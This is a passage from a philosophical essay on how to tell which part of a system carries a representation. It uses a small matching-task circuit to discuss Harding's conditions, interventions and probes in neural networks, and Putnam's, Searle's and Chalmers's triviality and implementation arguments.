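# Identifying the part of a system that carries a representation

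## What it means for a part of a system to carry information

A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, as a line on a map stands for a street. Cognitive scientists explain behaviour by attributing representations to brains. Computer scientists do the same with programs, including artificial neural networks, which are made of many simple connected units and get their behaviour from training rather than written rules. Both often also locate the representation in a particular part of the system, such as a group of cells or a pattern in a network's middle layers. Philosophers of mind and computation have long asked what would make such a claim true. Researchers can now read and overwrite every value inside a neural network, so experiments bear on the question too.

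Suppose a machine receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. It should answer yes to two diamonds followed by two smiling faces, and also to a diamond and a square followed by a smile and a frown, but no to two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown. Psychologists use tasks like this to study abstract thought in children and animals. If the machine always answers correctly, which part of it, if any, carries the information about whether the second pair matches?

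Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work with a circuit for this task that is small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1. A1 and A2 stand for the first pair (say, 1 for a diamond and 0 for a square), and A3 and A4 for the second (1 for a smile, 0 for a frown). Three more variables depend on them:

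- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B1 equals B2, and 0 otherwise.

C is the machine's output. On the input (1,1,1,0), which is two diamonds followed by a smile and a frown, B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0. If an experimenter holds B2 at 1 without changing the inputs, B1 is still 1, so the two intermediate values agree and C becomes 1. The machine then outputs yes, as it would if the faces matched.

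The seven values together, (1,1,1,0,1,0,0) in the undisturbed run, are the circuit's *total state*, its complete condition at one moment. The value of B2 is a *substate*, the condition of one part or aspect of the system, which can vary while the rest stays fixed. If B2 carries the verdict on the second pair, then B2 is the *bearer* of that information (philosophers more often write "vehicle"). The *content* is what must be true for the bearer to be right. When B2 is 1, the content is that the second pair match. The *referent* is whatever in the world the content is about, here the two faces and their expressions. An *intervention*, such as the experimenter's on B2, sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, whatever its normal causes would have made it.

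None of this depends on what the circuit is made of. B2 might be a voltage on a wire that counts as 1 above some threshold. A *mapping* is a rule that assigns states of a computation to states of a physical or lower-level system, and the system *implements* the computation if a mapping of the right sort holds between them. Geiger and colleagues also give a less obvious mapping. They write down a small neural network for the same task, in which two first-layer units together correspond to B2. One unit takes the value max(0, A3 − A4) and the other max(0, A4 − A3). B2 counts as 1 exactly when the two units are equal. A smile and a frown give 1 and 0, a frown and a smile give 0 and 1, and two matching faces give 0 and 0. Neither unit is enough to determine B2 alone, because the first is 0 both for matching faces and for a frown followed by a smile.

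In that network, the bearer seems to share the property it represents, since the two units are equal when the faces are. This is an accident of the design, because the circuit carries the same content on a single wire, which has no second wire to be equal to. The philosopher Hurley warned against this mistake of reading properties of the bearer into the content, or the reverse.

### Why one total state is not enough

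If we run the circuit only on (1,1,1,0), we can't tell which variable represents "the second pair differ". B2 is 0, but so are A4 and C. A single input also doesn't show whether 0 or 1 stands for difference. If 1 could, then A1, A2, A3 and B1 are candidates too. We can only narrow down these seven candidates by running the circuit on other inputs.

| Input (A1, A2, A3, A4) | B1 | B2 | C | Second pair |
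|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | differ |
| (1,1,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | match |
| (1,0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | differ |

From the first row to the second, the faces go from differing to matching but A4 stays at 0, so A4 was not tracking the match. B2 and C both change from 0 to 1. They diverge in the third row, where the faces differ again and B2 returns to 0 while C stays at 1. Across all 16 possible inputs, B2 correctly indicates whether the second pair matches. Each of the other six variables, taken alone, is correct for exactly 8 inputs, whether 1 is read as "match" or as "differ".

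An *activation* is the value, or list of values, that part of a neural network takes on a given input. Harding, one of the three authors, argued earlier in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) that a single activation carries no information by itself, because a message is informative only relative to a way of decoding it. The primary carrier of information is the pattern of activations across all the inputs of a task. For example, B2's current value of 0 means "different" only because of the values B2 takes across all the inputs.

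Even a full record of all 16 runs doesn't show what changing B2 would do. Suppose someone solders a lamp to B2 that lights whenever B2 is 1 and connects to nothing else. The lamp agrees with the facts on all 16 inputs, just as B2 does. But forcing B2 to 1 changes C, while forcing the lamp on does not. So the claim that B2 holds the verdict for this machine covers both what B2 would have been on other inputs and what would have followed if B2 had been different.

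An experimenter can set B2 without changing anything else, but neuroscientists rarely have that option. Mace points out in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that interventions in the brain alter several variables at once and that nobody can hold the other processes constant, which makes it hard to determine which of many candidates carries the representation.

### Harding's three conditions

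Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation. On that usage the lamp is one, and so is every wire in the circuit. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how philosophy, neuroscience, cognitive science and computer science employ the concept, keeps the neutral term "internal state" for anything one can measure in a system, whether or not it represents. Harding's account is meant to mark off the states that do. A part of a system represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three conditions:

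1. Information: the part bears information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the part could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property on some input.

For information Harding uses Shannon's mutual information, which measures how far knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let P be the fact of whether the second pair match. If all 16 inputs are equally likely, P is like a fair coin, and its uncertainty, or entropy, H(P) is 1 bit. Knowing B2 removes all of it:

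I(P; B2) = H(P) − H(P | B2) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

Knowing C removes none of the uncertainty about P, so C carries 0 bits about P. These figures depend on the range of inputs. If the first pair always matches, then B1 is always 1, C always equals B2, and C carries the full bit about P too.

Nobody can calculate the quantity directly in a large network, so researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. If the probe does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property. H(P) minus the probe's average loss (its error, in bits) gives a lower bound on how much information they carry.

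Testing whether the system uses the information requires an intervention. The experimenter reduces the information the part carries about the property, leaves any other information it carries unchanged, and checks whether the system does worse. In the circuit, if B2 is replaced with a coin toss, it carries 0 bits about the faces, and C is right half the time instead of always. Replacing the lamp with a coin toss has no effect on C, so the lamp meets the first condition but not the second.

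In the revised version of the paper, Harding adds that the output has to get worse in an expected way, and uses an example from a referee. A language model continuing the words "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If some part of the network holds information about whether the subject is singular or plural, erasing that information should move both probabilities to about 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also count as worse performance, but it wouldn't be evidence that the part had anything to do with singular and plural.

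Leaving everything else unchanged is easy in the circuit, because B2 carries a single verdict. In a neural network, one pattern of activations can carry information about many properties at once. An intervention aimed at the number of a noun may also disrupt what the same activations carried about the sentence's grammatical structure, and the output then gets worse because of that disruption rather than the change in number. Harding proposes training probes for the other properties as well and checking that their predictions hardly change. This check can cover only the properties someone has thought of, so Harding accepts that the evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

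The intervention from the start of the section also illustrates error. When the input is (1,1,1,0) and B2 is held at 1, B2 does not match the faces, and this makes C wrong. Harding's test for misrepresentation is to change the part to match the facts and check for an improvement. Here, setting B2 back to 0 makes C correct again. A1 is 1 on this input even though the faces differ, but this is not misrepresentation, because A1 carries no information about the faces under any reading.

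Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) leaves out the condition about error. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Robust behaviour is insensitive to small changes in the surroundings, but it need not be successful. Someone who reads an accurate map of Toronto with the compass rose pointing the wrong way will get lost as dependably as an ordinary user reaches their destination. Since neither correct nor incorrect representation explains success or failure by itself, Yetman sees no reason to include the possibility of error in the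 definition.

In the circuit, forcing B1 to 0 and B2 to 1 on input (1,1,1,0) makes both wrong, but the errors cancel and C is still 0, which is correct. So a part can be wrong without the whole failing, as Yetman holds. But Harding's condition requires only that error be possible, and the revised paper already allows that a wrong representation typically, though not always, makes performance worse.

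There is also a price for dropping it. Treat A3 and A4 together as one substate. That pair carries the full bit about whether A3 equals A4, and C depends on it, so it would seem to pass all four of Yetman's tests. What the pair cannot do is be wrong about whether A3 equals A4, because changing A4 changes the fact itself. The possibility of error is what separates a part that registers the match from the raw material in which the match consists. (If the property belongs to the faces outside the machine, a faulty camera could put A3 and A4 in error too, and the condition no longer tells them apart from B2.)

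Yetman's other complaint is harder to answer. Harding's conditions apply relative to a task, so strictly they support only the claim that B2 represents sameness for this task. Yetman wants representations to be general, in the way that a map of Toronto helps to explain journeys between any two points in the city. Geiger and colleagues make a related observation about a child who solves the task with shapes and faces. If the child really follows the circuit's method, replacing the faces with up and down arrows should cause no trouble. If it does, then whatever corresponds to B2 in the child represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain. One experiment on one task supports the task-relative claim, but people who say where a representation is usually mean the general one, which needs evidence from more tasks.

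### Three questions that are easy to run together

"What does this machine represent, and where?" is really several questions, and an answer to one of them can leave the others open.

Correct answers do not determine which computation a system implements. A machine that looks up each of the 16 inputs in a stored table of answers would match the circuit on every input without ever comparing A3 with A4. Yetman notes that a look-up table can produce the same outputs as any system that computes a finite function by means of representations. Triviality arguments lead to the much stronger conclusion that, without limits on the mapping, almost any physical system implements almost any computation.

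Knowing what a system computes is not enough to know which part of it carries a given value. The circuit and the small neural network make the same comparisons, but in the circuit one wire carries the result for the second pair, while in the network the relation between two units carries it. In theories of causal abstraction, we look for the part that carries a value by matching interventions on the detailed system with interventions on the simpler computation.

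What B2's value is about depends partly on what the circuit's inputs are connected to. Suppose A3 and A4 are connected to a detector of arrows and the circuit itself stays the same. B2 has the same causes and effects within the circuit as before, and forcing it to 1 changes C as before, but a 1 on B2 is now about directions instead of facial expressions. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have content, and ask only how the parts in between acquire theirs. Theories of reference address what connects the inputs to faces or to anything else.

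The philosopher Frances Egan includes part of this separation in her account of computational models. As Shagrir explains in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, one mapping groups physical states into bearers, and another assigns mathematical values to those bearers. Sorting the voltages on B2's wire into "high" and "low" belongs to the first mapping, and reading "high" as the number 1 belongs to the second. Neither mapping relates the voltages to faces. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which makes a similar distinction for machine learning, causal study of a network's inner workings could help identify the bearers, but a theory of representation still has to explain how a state gets one determinate content when it is causally and statistically related to many things.

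Yetman observes that machine-learning researchers use "feature" sometimes for the bearer and sometimes for the content. This usage tends to hide the difference between the two. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), drawing on the philosopher David Chalmers, adds that the word also hides differences among contents, since a network might represent an object, a property or a relation. B2's content is a relation, but inspecting the wire would not reveal that.

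## The view that almost any mapping will do

Sorting the voltages on B2's wire at a threshold is only one way to group them. We could sort them differently, and we could also sort the states of a brain or a rock. The *simple mapping account* allows any sorting, provided that the groups follow one another in the order the computation prescribes. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, gives a version with two conditions. A physical system P implements a computational model M if and only if:

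1. There is a grouping of P's total states into types, and a function f that assigns a state of M to each type.
2. Whenever P is in a state of type p1, where f(p1) = m1, and the rules of M take m1 to m2, P goes into a state of type p2, where f(p2) = m2.

Much of the account's appeal is that it doesn't mention materials, so a brain, a robot and a Martian could all carry out the same computation in very different hardware. Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, favours it because it starts from the mathematical theory of computation and adds no further assumptions. But its conditions also don't limit which total states may share a type. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle concluded from this that almost everything computes almost everything.

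### Putnam's rock

Putnam, who had earlier defended the view that the mind is computational, set out a proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through the proof using a rock as the system and an automaton with no inputs that alternates between two states, A and B.

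1. Take the rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and divide the time into seven intervals of a minute each.
2. Collect all the total states that the rock is in during the first minute, and call this collection s1. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s7.
3. Write down what the machine does in seven steps: A, B, A, B, A, B, A.
4. Define A as "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7", and B as "s2 or s4 or s6".

The rock is now in A for the first minute, in B for the second, and so on, so it meets both conditions for those seven minutes. Changing the grouping is enough to match the rock to a different machine. The last column below shows a grouping for a machine that cycles through three states, C, D and E.

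| Minute starting | Rock's states | Two-state machine | Three-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | C |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | D |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | E |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | C |
| 12:04 | s5 | A | D |
| 12:05 | s6 | B | E |
| 12:06 | s7 | A | C |

The proof works only if the seven collections do not overlap. If the rock were in the same total state at 12:00:30 and at 12:01:30, that state would belong to both A and B. Putnam rules this out with a Principle of Noncyclical Behaviour, which holds that an ordinary system is in different total states at different times, because electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from some natural clock always reaches it. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument. He notes that signals from several sources might cancel out, but adds that the result would be strong enough even if it held only for systems that never repeat a state.

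Putnam also wants being in A to *cause* the rock to go into B, and for this he relies on a Principle of Physical Continuity. A mathematically omniscient being who knew that the rock was in A at a certain time, and knew the conditions at its boundary at that time, could work out the rock's exact total state. From that state, the laws of nature and the later boundary conditions, the being could work out everything the rock did next.

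Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" is only a list of unrelated states rather than a genuine state, because he knows of no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. Ordinary mappings use such lists too. For example, in the small neural network for the matching task, B2 is 0 when its two units are at 1 and 0 *or* at 0 and 1. Putnam's states also keep the same definition over time. He uses the clock to pick out the total states, but each one then belongs to A or B whenever it occurs.

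Curtis-Trudel gives a more general argument, which needs only that the system have as many state types as the machine has states. Pair them off with a function f, and let T be the machine's rule. Then define a rule T* on the physical types:

T*(p1) = p2 exactly when T(f(p1)) = f(p2).

T* mirrors T because we copied it from T. This is a standard technique in mathematical logic, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the rock obeys T*. The second condition of the account requires the rock to actually go from each type to the next. Putnam's construction meets this condition for the seven minutes by using the order of events, since it defines s2 as whatever came after s1.

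### Searle's wall

Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reaches a similar conclusion without a proof. He writes that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any the brain runs.

Searle thinks that a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring causal relations among the program's states, but his deeper argument would still apply. A heart pumps blood whether or not anyone regards it as a pump, whereas a voltage is a 1 only because someone treats it as one. Observers therefore assign computational states to a physical system rather than discover them there. In his comparison, we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they function as chairs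 only for someone who uses them that way. The user of a shop-bought computer fills the role of observer, but nobody does so for the brain, so Searle concludes that no fact about the brain alone could make it a computer.

Observers do have some freedom of this kind. Curtis-Trudel describes a circuit that puts out 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts counts as 1, the circuit computes AND (1 only if both inputs are 1). If 5 volts counts as 0, the same circuit computes OR (1 if at least one input is 1). But the output is on the same wire either way. Searle himself allows that we could discover a pattern of brain events with the structure of a program. An observer can decide whether a 1 on B2 stands for "match" or "differ", but whatever the observer decides, forcing B2 changes the circuit's answer and forcing the lamp soldered to it does not. An observer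 who wants to move the bearer to another part of the machine also needs Putnam's freedom to regroup the states.

### What this does to claims about bearers

Suppose the matching circuit has a metal casing, and we run the circuit once on each of its 16 inputs. By Putnam's principle the casing is never in the same total state twice, so the 16 runs give 16 separate collections of casing states. The second pair match in 8 of the runs. If we label those 8 collections "match" and the rest "differ", the casing's states give the correct verdict on the second pair for every input, just as B2 does. On Harding's measure, the casing carries the full bit of information over the 16 runs. With other groupings, it would carry the verdict on the first pair, or the results of 16 coin tosses in another room.

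Sixteen collections can be sorted under two labels in 2^16 = 65,536 ways, one for each possible sequence of 16 verdicts. A perfect match was therefore certain before anyone examined the casing, so it can't be evidence about the casing. If the simple mapping account is a complete account of bearing information, every part that never repeats a state can be said to carry any information we like.

The view also weakens explanations of what a system does. Curtis-Trudel's example is a laptop that takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n digits. We might explain this by saying that it runs selection sort and would have been faster with merge sort. If the laptop runs every sorting method at once, this explanation fails, because it depends on the laptop running selection sort and not merge sort. Similarly, "the circuit answered no because its verdict on the second pair was 0" explains little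 if an equally good mapping makes that verdict 1.

Putnam accepted that we can't interpret a system's inputs and outputs however we like. For automata with inputs and outputs, he claimed only that a system with the right behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers illustrates this claim with two machines. The first outputs 0 whatever its input. The second calculates at length whether its input is a prime number, then outputs 0 either way. If Putnam is right, whatever implements the first machine also implements the second, and fixing the inputs and outputs still leaves us free to put any intermediate value wherever we like. A look-up table for the matching task would then contain a B2, although it never compares the faces.

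### Living with the result

Most philosophers have responded by adding conditions to the simple mapping account. Schweizer keeps the account and looks for the mistake elsewhere. He reconstructs the argument that it would ruin a computational theory of mind:

1. A bucket of water has no mind.
2. The brain's status as a mind depends fundamentally on its implementing the right computation.
3. Suppose that this computation is L.
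4. On the simple mapping account, some mapping makes the bucket an implementation of L.
5. Anything that implements the right computation has a mind.

It follows that the bucket has a mind, which contradicts the first premise. Schweizer accepts the fourth premise and rejects the fifth, which Chalmers has named the computational sufficiency thesis. He points out that other sciences have no comparable thesis. Geologists have no simple sufficient condition for being a tectonic plate, and being a cognitive system is a matter of degree, on a continuum from amoebas to humans. No one thinks the simple mapping account threatens electrical engineering, either.

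His counterexample is an imagined case in which cognitive scientists successfully explain how people hold intelligent conversations. Their theory uses a *language of thought*, L, an inner code in which beliefs and desires are relations to sentences in the head. They require L's inputs and outputs to correspond to real questions and answers, just as those of a vending machine model must correspond to real coins and cans. They also require the steps between them to follow the causal pathways that neuroscientists find in the brain. If L's rules make A the next state, and the mapping pairs A with a neural state N, the theory predicts that the brain will go into N. It also predicts what people will say in reply to questions they haven't heard before.

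If these predictions keep coming true, we can learn a great deal about the brain from L. A mapping from L to the bucket also exists, but the bucket holds no conversations, so L has nothing to explain there. Schweizer answers the triviality objection with "Yes, and so what?" He concludes that the simple mapping account and a substantive theory of the mind can both be true, so the objection is invalid.

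This seems sound as a defence of theories of mind, provided one is willing to give up the fifth premise. It doesn't transfer directly to bearers, because the argument about the casing had no premise about what is sufficient for a mind, and so has no equivalent of the fifth premise to reject. The restriction on mappings within a research project does help. B2 is part of the pathway from the faces to the answer and the casing isn't, so anyone explaining the circuit's answers has an objective reason to choose B2.

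But this reason comes from the causal pathway, which the simple mapping account leaves out. Schweizer insists that such restrictions belong to a particular explanatory project and do not define implementation. In his view, the brain implements any number of other computations at the same time, and more than one mapping of L onto it may meet all the researchers' requirements. Suppose two such mappings predict the same replies and fit the known pathways equally well, but locate the belief that it is raining in different groups of cells. Further experiments might favour one of them. If no experiment could, Schweizer would have to say that there is no fact about which cells carry the belief. So his view allows facts about bearers only relative to a project, and only as far as the project's causal evidence can separate the candidates.

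Curtis-Trudel also accepts the result, and treats implementation as relative to a *labelling scheme*, a way of grouping a system's states and assigning values to them. Curtis-Trudel compares this to Gottlob Frege's remark that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what to count. The pile may be 52 cards and one pack, and neither count makes the other trivial. Likewise, the rock implements every automaton only if we change the scheme for each one. Once we fix a scheme that suits electronic circuits, whether a given device computes AND is an empirical question.

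This works well for schemes that we can state in advance, such as "above the threshold counts as 1", but less well for Putnam's. Curtis-Trudel says that if we fix the labelling on which the rock runs A, B, A, we can predict that whenever it is in B, it will be in A next. But we must already know which states the rock goes through to draw up that labelling, so we learn nothing new from the prediction. Curtis-Trudel grants that describing the rock this way is unilluminating, and prefers schemes that also work in new situations.

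### The runs that never happened

Putnam's grouping covers only the states that the rock was actually in between 12:00 and 12:07. If a cloud had passed over at 12:02, the rock would have cooled slightly and perhaps entered states that belong to neither A nor B. The proof avoids such cases by assuming that the omniscient being knows the boundary conditions at later times. Chalmers objects that this is illegitimate, because to show that A leads to B, Putnam would have to derive the rock's state in the second minute from its state in the first, without already knowing what will reach the rock during the second.

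The machine may also have states that this run doesn't reach. Suppose its rules take A to B and B to A, but also F to G and G to H. Putnam's construction pairs no physical state with F, so it doesn't specify what the rock would do in F. It reproduces one run of the machine and leaves out the rest of its rules. For automata without inputs, Chalmers finds that a system with a clock and a dial can make up for both omissions. Inputs make the task harder, because one state must then lead to different successors depending on the input.

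The casing has the same weakness. If we run the circuit a second time on (1,1,1,0), B2's voltage falls below the threshold again, but the casing is in a total state we never labelled. And if an experimenter could return the casing to one of its "match" states during that run, C would still be 0, because the casing, unlike B2, has no effect on C.

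## The view that causal organisation fixes the parts

The casing could carry the verdict on the second pair only because the simple mapping account places no condition on what the casing would have done in other circumstances. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993), Chalmers (2012) holds that a system implements a computation only if the causes and effects among its states follow the same pattern as the computation's rules. On this stricter view, the part that carries a value is whichever one has the right causal relations to the other parts, regardless of how anyone describes it. It's hard to define "the right causal relations" in a way that excludes rocks and casings but includes real computers, and perhaps brains.

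### A clock and a dial

Chalmers reads the rule "if the system is in state p, it goes into state q" as a claim about what would happen as well as what did happen, and calls this a *strong conditional*. It must hold however the system comes to be in p, except perhaps in extraordinary circumstances. To implement an automaton, a system must satisfy a strong conditional for every one of the automaton's rules. A videotape of someone's life fails this test, as Putnam's rock does, because it couldn't have gone differently if events around it had.

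Putnam had already answered a related demand, that we say what would have happened if the rock had *not* been in A. To do so, we seem to need to know which imagined situations are most like the actual one, and likeness is vague. Chalmers replies that his conditionals cover all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in A, just as the law of gravity covers all bodies with mass, so they don't involve likeness.

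However, Chalmers goes on to show that a rock can satisfy strong conditionals if it has two extra parts:

- A *clock* goes through a sequence of states without repeating any of them, whatever happens around it.
- A *dial* has as many settings as we need and stays at whichever one it is put in.

The clock could be a watch that also shows the full date, and the dial could be a movable mark on the rock. The clock alone is enough for the machine that alternates between A and B. We count odd readings as A and even readings as B, and a passing cloud no longer disrupts the sequence because the clock keeps going.

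We need the dial for states that a run never reaches. Take a two-state machine with the rules A → B and B → B. If it starts in B, it stays there and A never comes up. We can label the combinations of clock reading and dial setting like this:

| Clock reading | Dial at 1 | Dial at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | B | B |
| 3 | B | B |
| 4 | B | B |

The dial is at 1, so the rock is in B throughout. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the rock would have been in A and then gone into B, as the rules require. So the rock satisfies the rule for A even though it never enters A. A larger machine may need more dial settings, and the rules would fail if the clock reached a last reading. If these conditions are met, anything that contains a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton without inputs.

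Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong way to describe a mind. Each of their states has only one successor, so they can describe only a few sequences of states that end in loops. But adding inputs isn't enough if the system records them, with a different physical state for each possible sequence of inputs. We can then label each physical state with the state that the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. With a dial added for the unreached states, the system implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Chalmers accepts that his device that always outputs 0 would then implement the prime tester too, and calls the result counterintuitive.

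The matching task needs only a small record, because the circuit keeps nothing from earlier inputs. The record could be a wheel with 16 positions, one for each input, and an answer printed beside each position. On (1,1,1,0) the wheel turns to a position marked "no". We label that position "B1 is 1 and B2 is 0", and label the other 15 in the same way. The labels are right for every input, although nothing in the device compares A3 with A4.

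### States made of parts

The labels on the wheel apply to its position as a whole, whereas B1 and B2 are two values that together make up the circuit's internal state. To capture this structure, Chalmers introduces the *combinatorial-state automaton*, or CSA. Its internal state is a vector, that is, an ordered list [S1, …, Sn] in which each element can take a limited number of values. The rules give each element's next value as a function of the whole previous list and the inputs. A physical system implements a CSA if it meets these conditions:

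1. We can divide its internal states into substates [s1, …, sn], each of which is the condition of a distinct physical region.
2. There is a mapping from the substates of each region onto the values of the corresponding element, with similar mappings for inputs and outputs.
3. Take any rule ([I1, …, Ik], [S1, …, Sn]) → ([S1′, …, Sn′], [O1, …, Ol]), where the I's are inputs and the O's are outputs. If the system has the inputs and internal state that map to the left side, this causes it to enter the state and produce the outputs that map to the right side.

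The first condition requires all the physical differences that affect an element's value to lie within a limited region, and each element to have its own region. If an element depends on only a few others, the third condition can cover just those few.

For the matching circuit, the inputs are [A1, A2, A3, A4], the internal state is [B1, B2] and the output is C. The rules are the same as the circuit's, except that C depends on the previous values of B1 and B2, so the answer comes one step after the faces. Sixteen possible inputs and four internal states give 64 transitions. Since B1, B2 and C each depend on only two values, these reduce to 12 causal claims, four for each. One claim is that if B1 and B2 are both 1, C becomes 1. This must be true even if the faces differed and an experimenter set B2 to 1. So the effect of that intervention is part of what it means for the circuit to implement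 this automaton.

The circuit meets the conditions because B1 and B2 are on separate wires, but the casing fails them because no region of it affects C. Chalmers also thinks Searle's wall almost certainly lacks the causal organisation to run WordStar.

The wheel fails because it has only one region for two elements. We could define "B2 is 1" as "the wheel is at one of these eight positions" and "B1 is 1" by a different set of eight, and both definitions would be right on every run. But Chalmers shows that if we allow such definitions, anything that implements an ordinary finite automaton also implements the corresponding CSA, so the extra structure makes no difference.

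We can see the physical difference by trying to set B2 to 1. In the circuit, we can apply 5 volts to B2's wire without knowing the value of B1. On the wheel, B1 is 1 at some of the eight positions where B2 is 1 and 0 at others, so we would have to look up B1 first and then choose a position that preserved it. Only the circuit has a separate part for B2 that can change on its own.

Chalmers admits that his definition still allows some false implementations. Suppose three regions contain strings a, b and c, and that on input I each region changes to the combined string abcI. Every region then records the whole history, so we can label the region with any value the automaton requires. But the strings roughly triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they are at least 3^100 (about 5 × 10^47) times as long, which is too long for any real system to hold. Chalmers would like to exclude such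 systems anyway, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

### Is the CSA the right description?

Chalmers claims that we can translate other kinds of computation into combinatorial-state automata (CSAs) and so learn what it takes to implement them. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that the translation loses information about how a machine works. A Turing machine, for example, is an idealised computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape. The rules belong to the head and the data to the tape, and to get from square 1 to square 15,000 the head must pass every square between. In a CSA, head and tape are elements of one long list, and any element can depend directly on any other. Sprevak objects that adding these distinctions to the CSA would mean rebuilding the Turing machine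 inside it, and that every other kind of computer would need different additions.

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-State Automata and Models of Computation*, makes a similar complaint, that CSAs do not show algorithms clearly and can do any computation in a single step. For the matching task, we could write a CSA in which C depends directly on all four inputs, with no B1 or B2. Brown adds that, without further restrictions, CSAs can "compute" functions that no computer can. (This requires infinitely many elements, and Chalmers confines himself to finite lists.)

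These objections count against using CSAs as a general theory of computation, but less against using them to test a claim about a bearer. The automata with and without B2 are different, and the wheel implements only the one without it. We can use the definition to check whether a system has the parts we propose, but we need another way to decide which parts to propose. Egan (2012) argues that working models in cognitive science typically don't meet Chalmers's definition. She also thinks that strange implementations like Putnam's don't threaten those models once we consider how a system uses the computation.

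Sprevak also asks what kind of relation a mapping is. If mappings depend on minds, then so does implementation, and cognitive scientists can't use it to explain minds. If they don't, we may have to accept that mathematical objects exist. The same questions arise when we measure temperature, because we pair a physical state with a number. Sprevak thinks these questions are still a problem for Chalmers, but they don't favour one location for B2 over another.

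The last of the three challenges concerns triviality and bears directly on locations. Sprevak points out that we can replace any list of values with a single number, using powers of primes. If we write the circuit's internal state as 2^B1 × 3^B2, its four possible states become 1, 2, 3 and 6. This automaton has the same states and transitions as the CSA, but it no longer has separate elements. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't make implementation any harder, and nearly all of the added difficulty has to come from the requirement for separate regions.

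Sprevak argues that this requirement is not enough. We can mark off several neighbouring regions in any open system, such as a rock, and Putnam's argument implies that each region implements any finite automaton we choose. If we treat what happens at the shared borders as inputs and outputs, the regions together go through the transitions of any CSA.

Sprevak says it isn't hard to make these transitions hold in situations that never arose, but does not show how. Chalmers's discussion suggests it would be harder than that. If we changed only one region, each of the others would have to respond correctly to the new combination. A region that recorded only its own history and the input could not do this, which is why the strings in Chalmers's false implementation had to include every other region's string.

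### The bucket that sells drinks

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith found a way to get the right behaviour from an ordinary object without astronomical growth. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* explains the argument with a vending machine that takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells a Coke for 15 cents. The machine needs three internal states, for credits of 0, 5 and 10 cents. In the thought experiment, a bucket of water replaces the machine's insides. Each coin leaves the water in a new physical state and makes a slightly different pattern of ripples. A designer who knew the water well enough could build a detector that recognised each pattern and released nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and change. Over a limited period, the bucket and detector would behave exactly like the vending machine. The water in effect records the coins, and the detector serves as a complicated output stage that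 sorts the records.

Godfrey-Smith has a very similar argument against CSAs. Schiller responds that two physical states can count as the same computational state only if both fit the mapping and swapping one for the other doesn't change how the system behaves from then on. On the strict reading that Schiller prefers, nobody may adjust the detector after the swap. In a real vending machine, a credit of 10 cents works the same way whether it came from one coin or two. In the bucket, one 10-cent coin and two 5-cent coins leave the water in different states. Schiller argues that swapping these states produces ripples that the detector wasn't built to sort.

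This argument seems to depend on how many coins the designer prepared for. Suppose the ripples depend only on the state of the water and the coin. If we put the water into its two-coin state after one coin, the next coin makes a pattern that the detector already sorts correctly. New patterns appear only when later coins take the water beyond the sequences the designer planned for. If the designer had prepared for twice as many coins as the machine would ever receive, the machine could apparently pass the swapping test too.

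The constraint also allows some cases that we may want to exclude. We could replace the wheel with four memory cells that copy the inputs, and keep the printed list of answers. Cells 1 and 2 form one region, and cells 3 and 4 another. We count B1 as 1 when cells 1 and 2 agree, and B2 as 1 when cells 3 and 4 agree. All 64 transitions now hold, with a separate region for each element. Changing cells 3 and 4 from (0,0) to (1,1) doesn't change the answer. But the device still only looks up answers, and only our mapping compares the faces.

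### Limits on what a part may reveal

Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives a similar example with a weighing scale. We can adapt it to the matching task by using weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 grams for A1 to A4, each with its own spot on the scale. We put on the weight for each input that is 1, so (1,1,1,0) gives 14 grams. Every combination of inputs gives a different total, so we can label each of the 16 totals with the correct answer, which is "no" for 14. The weights and the pointer are in different places, and nothing grows from step to step. By Chalmers's definition, an ordinary scale seems to compute the answer.

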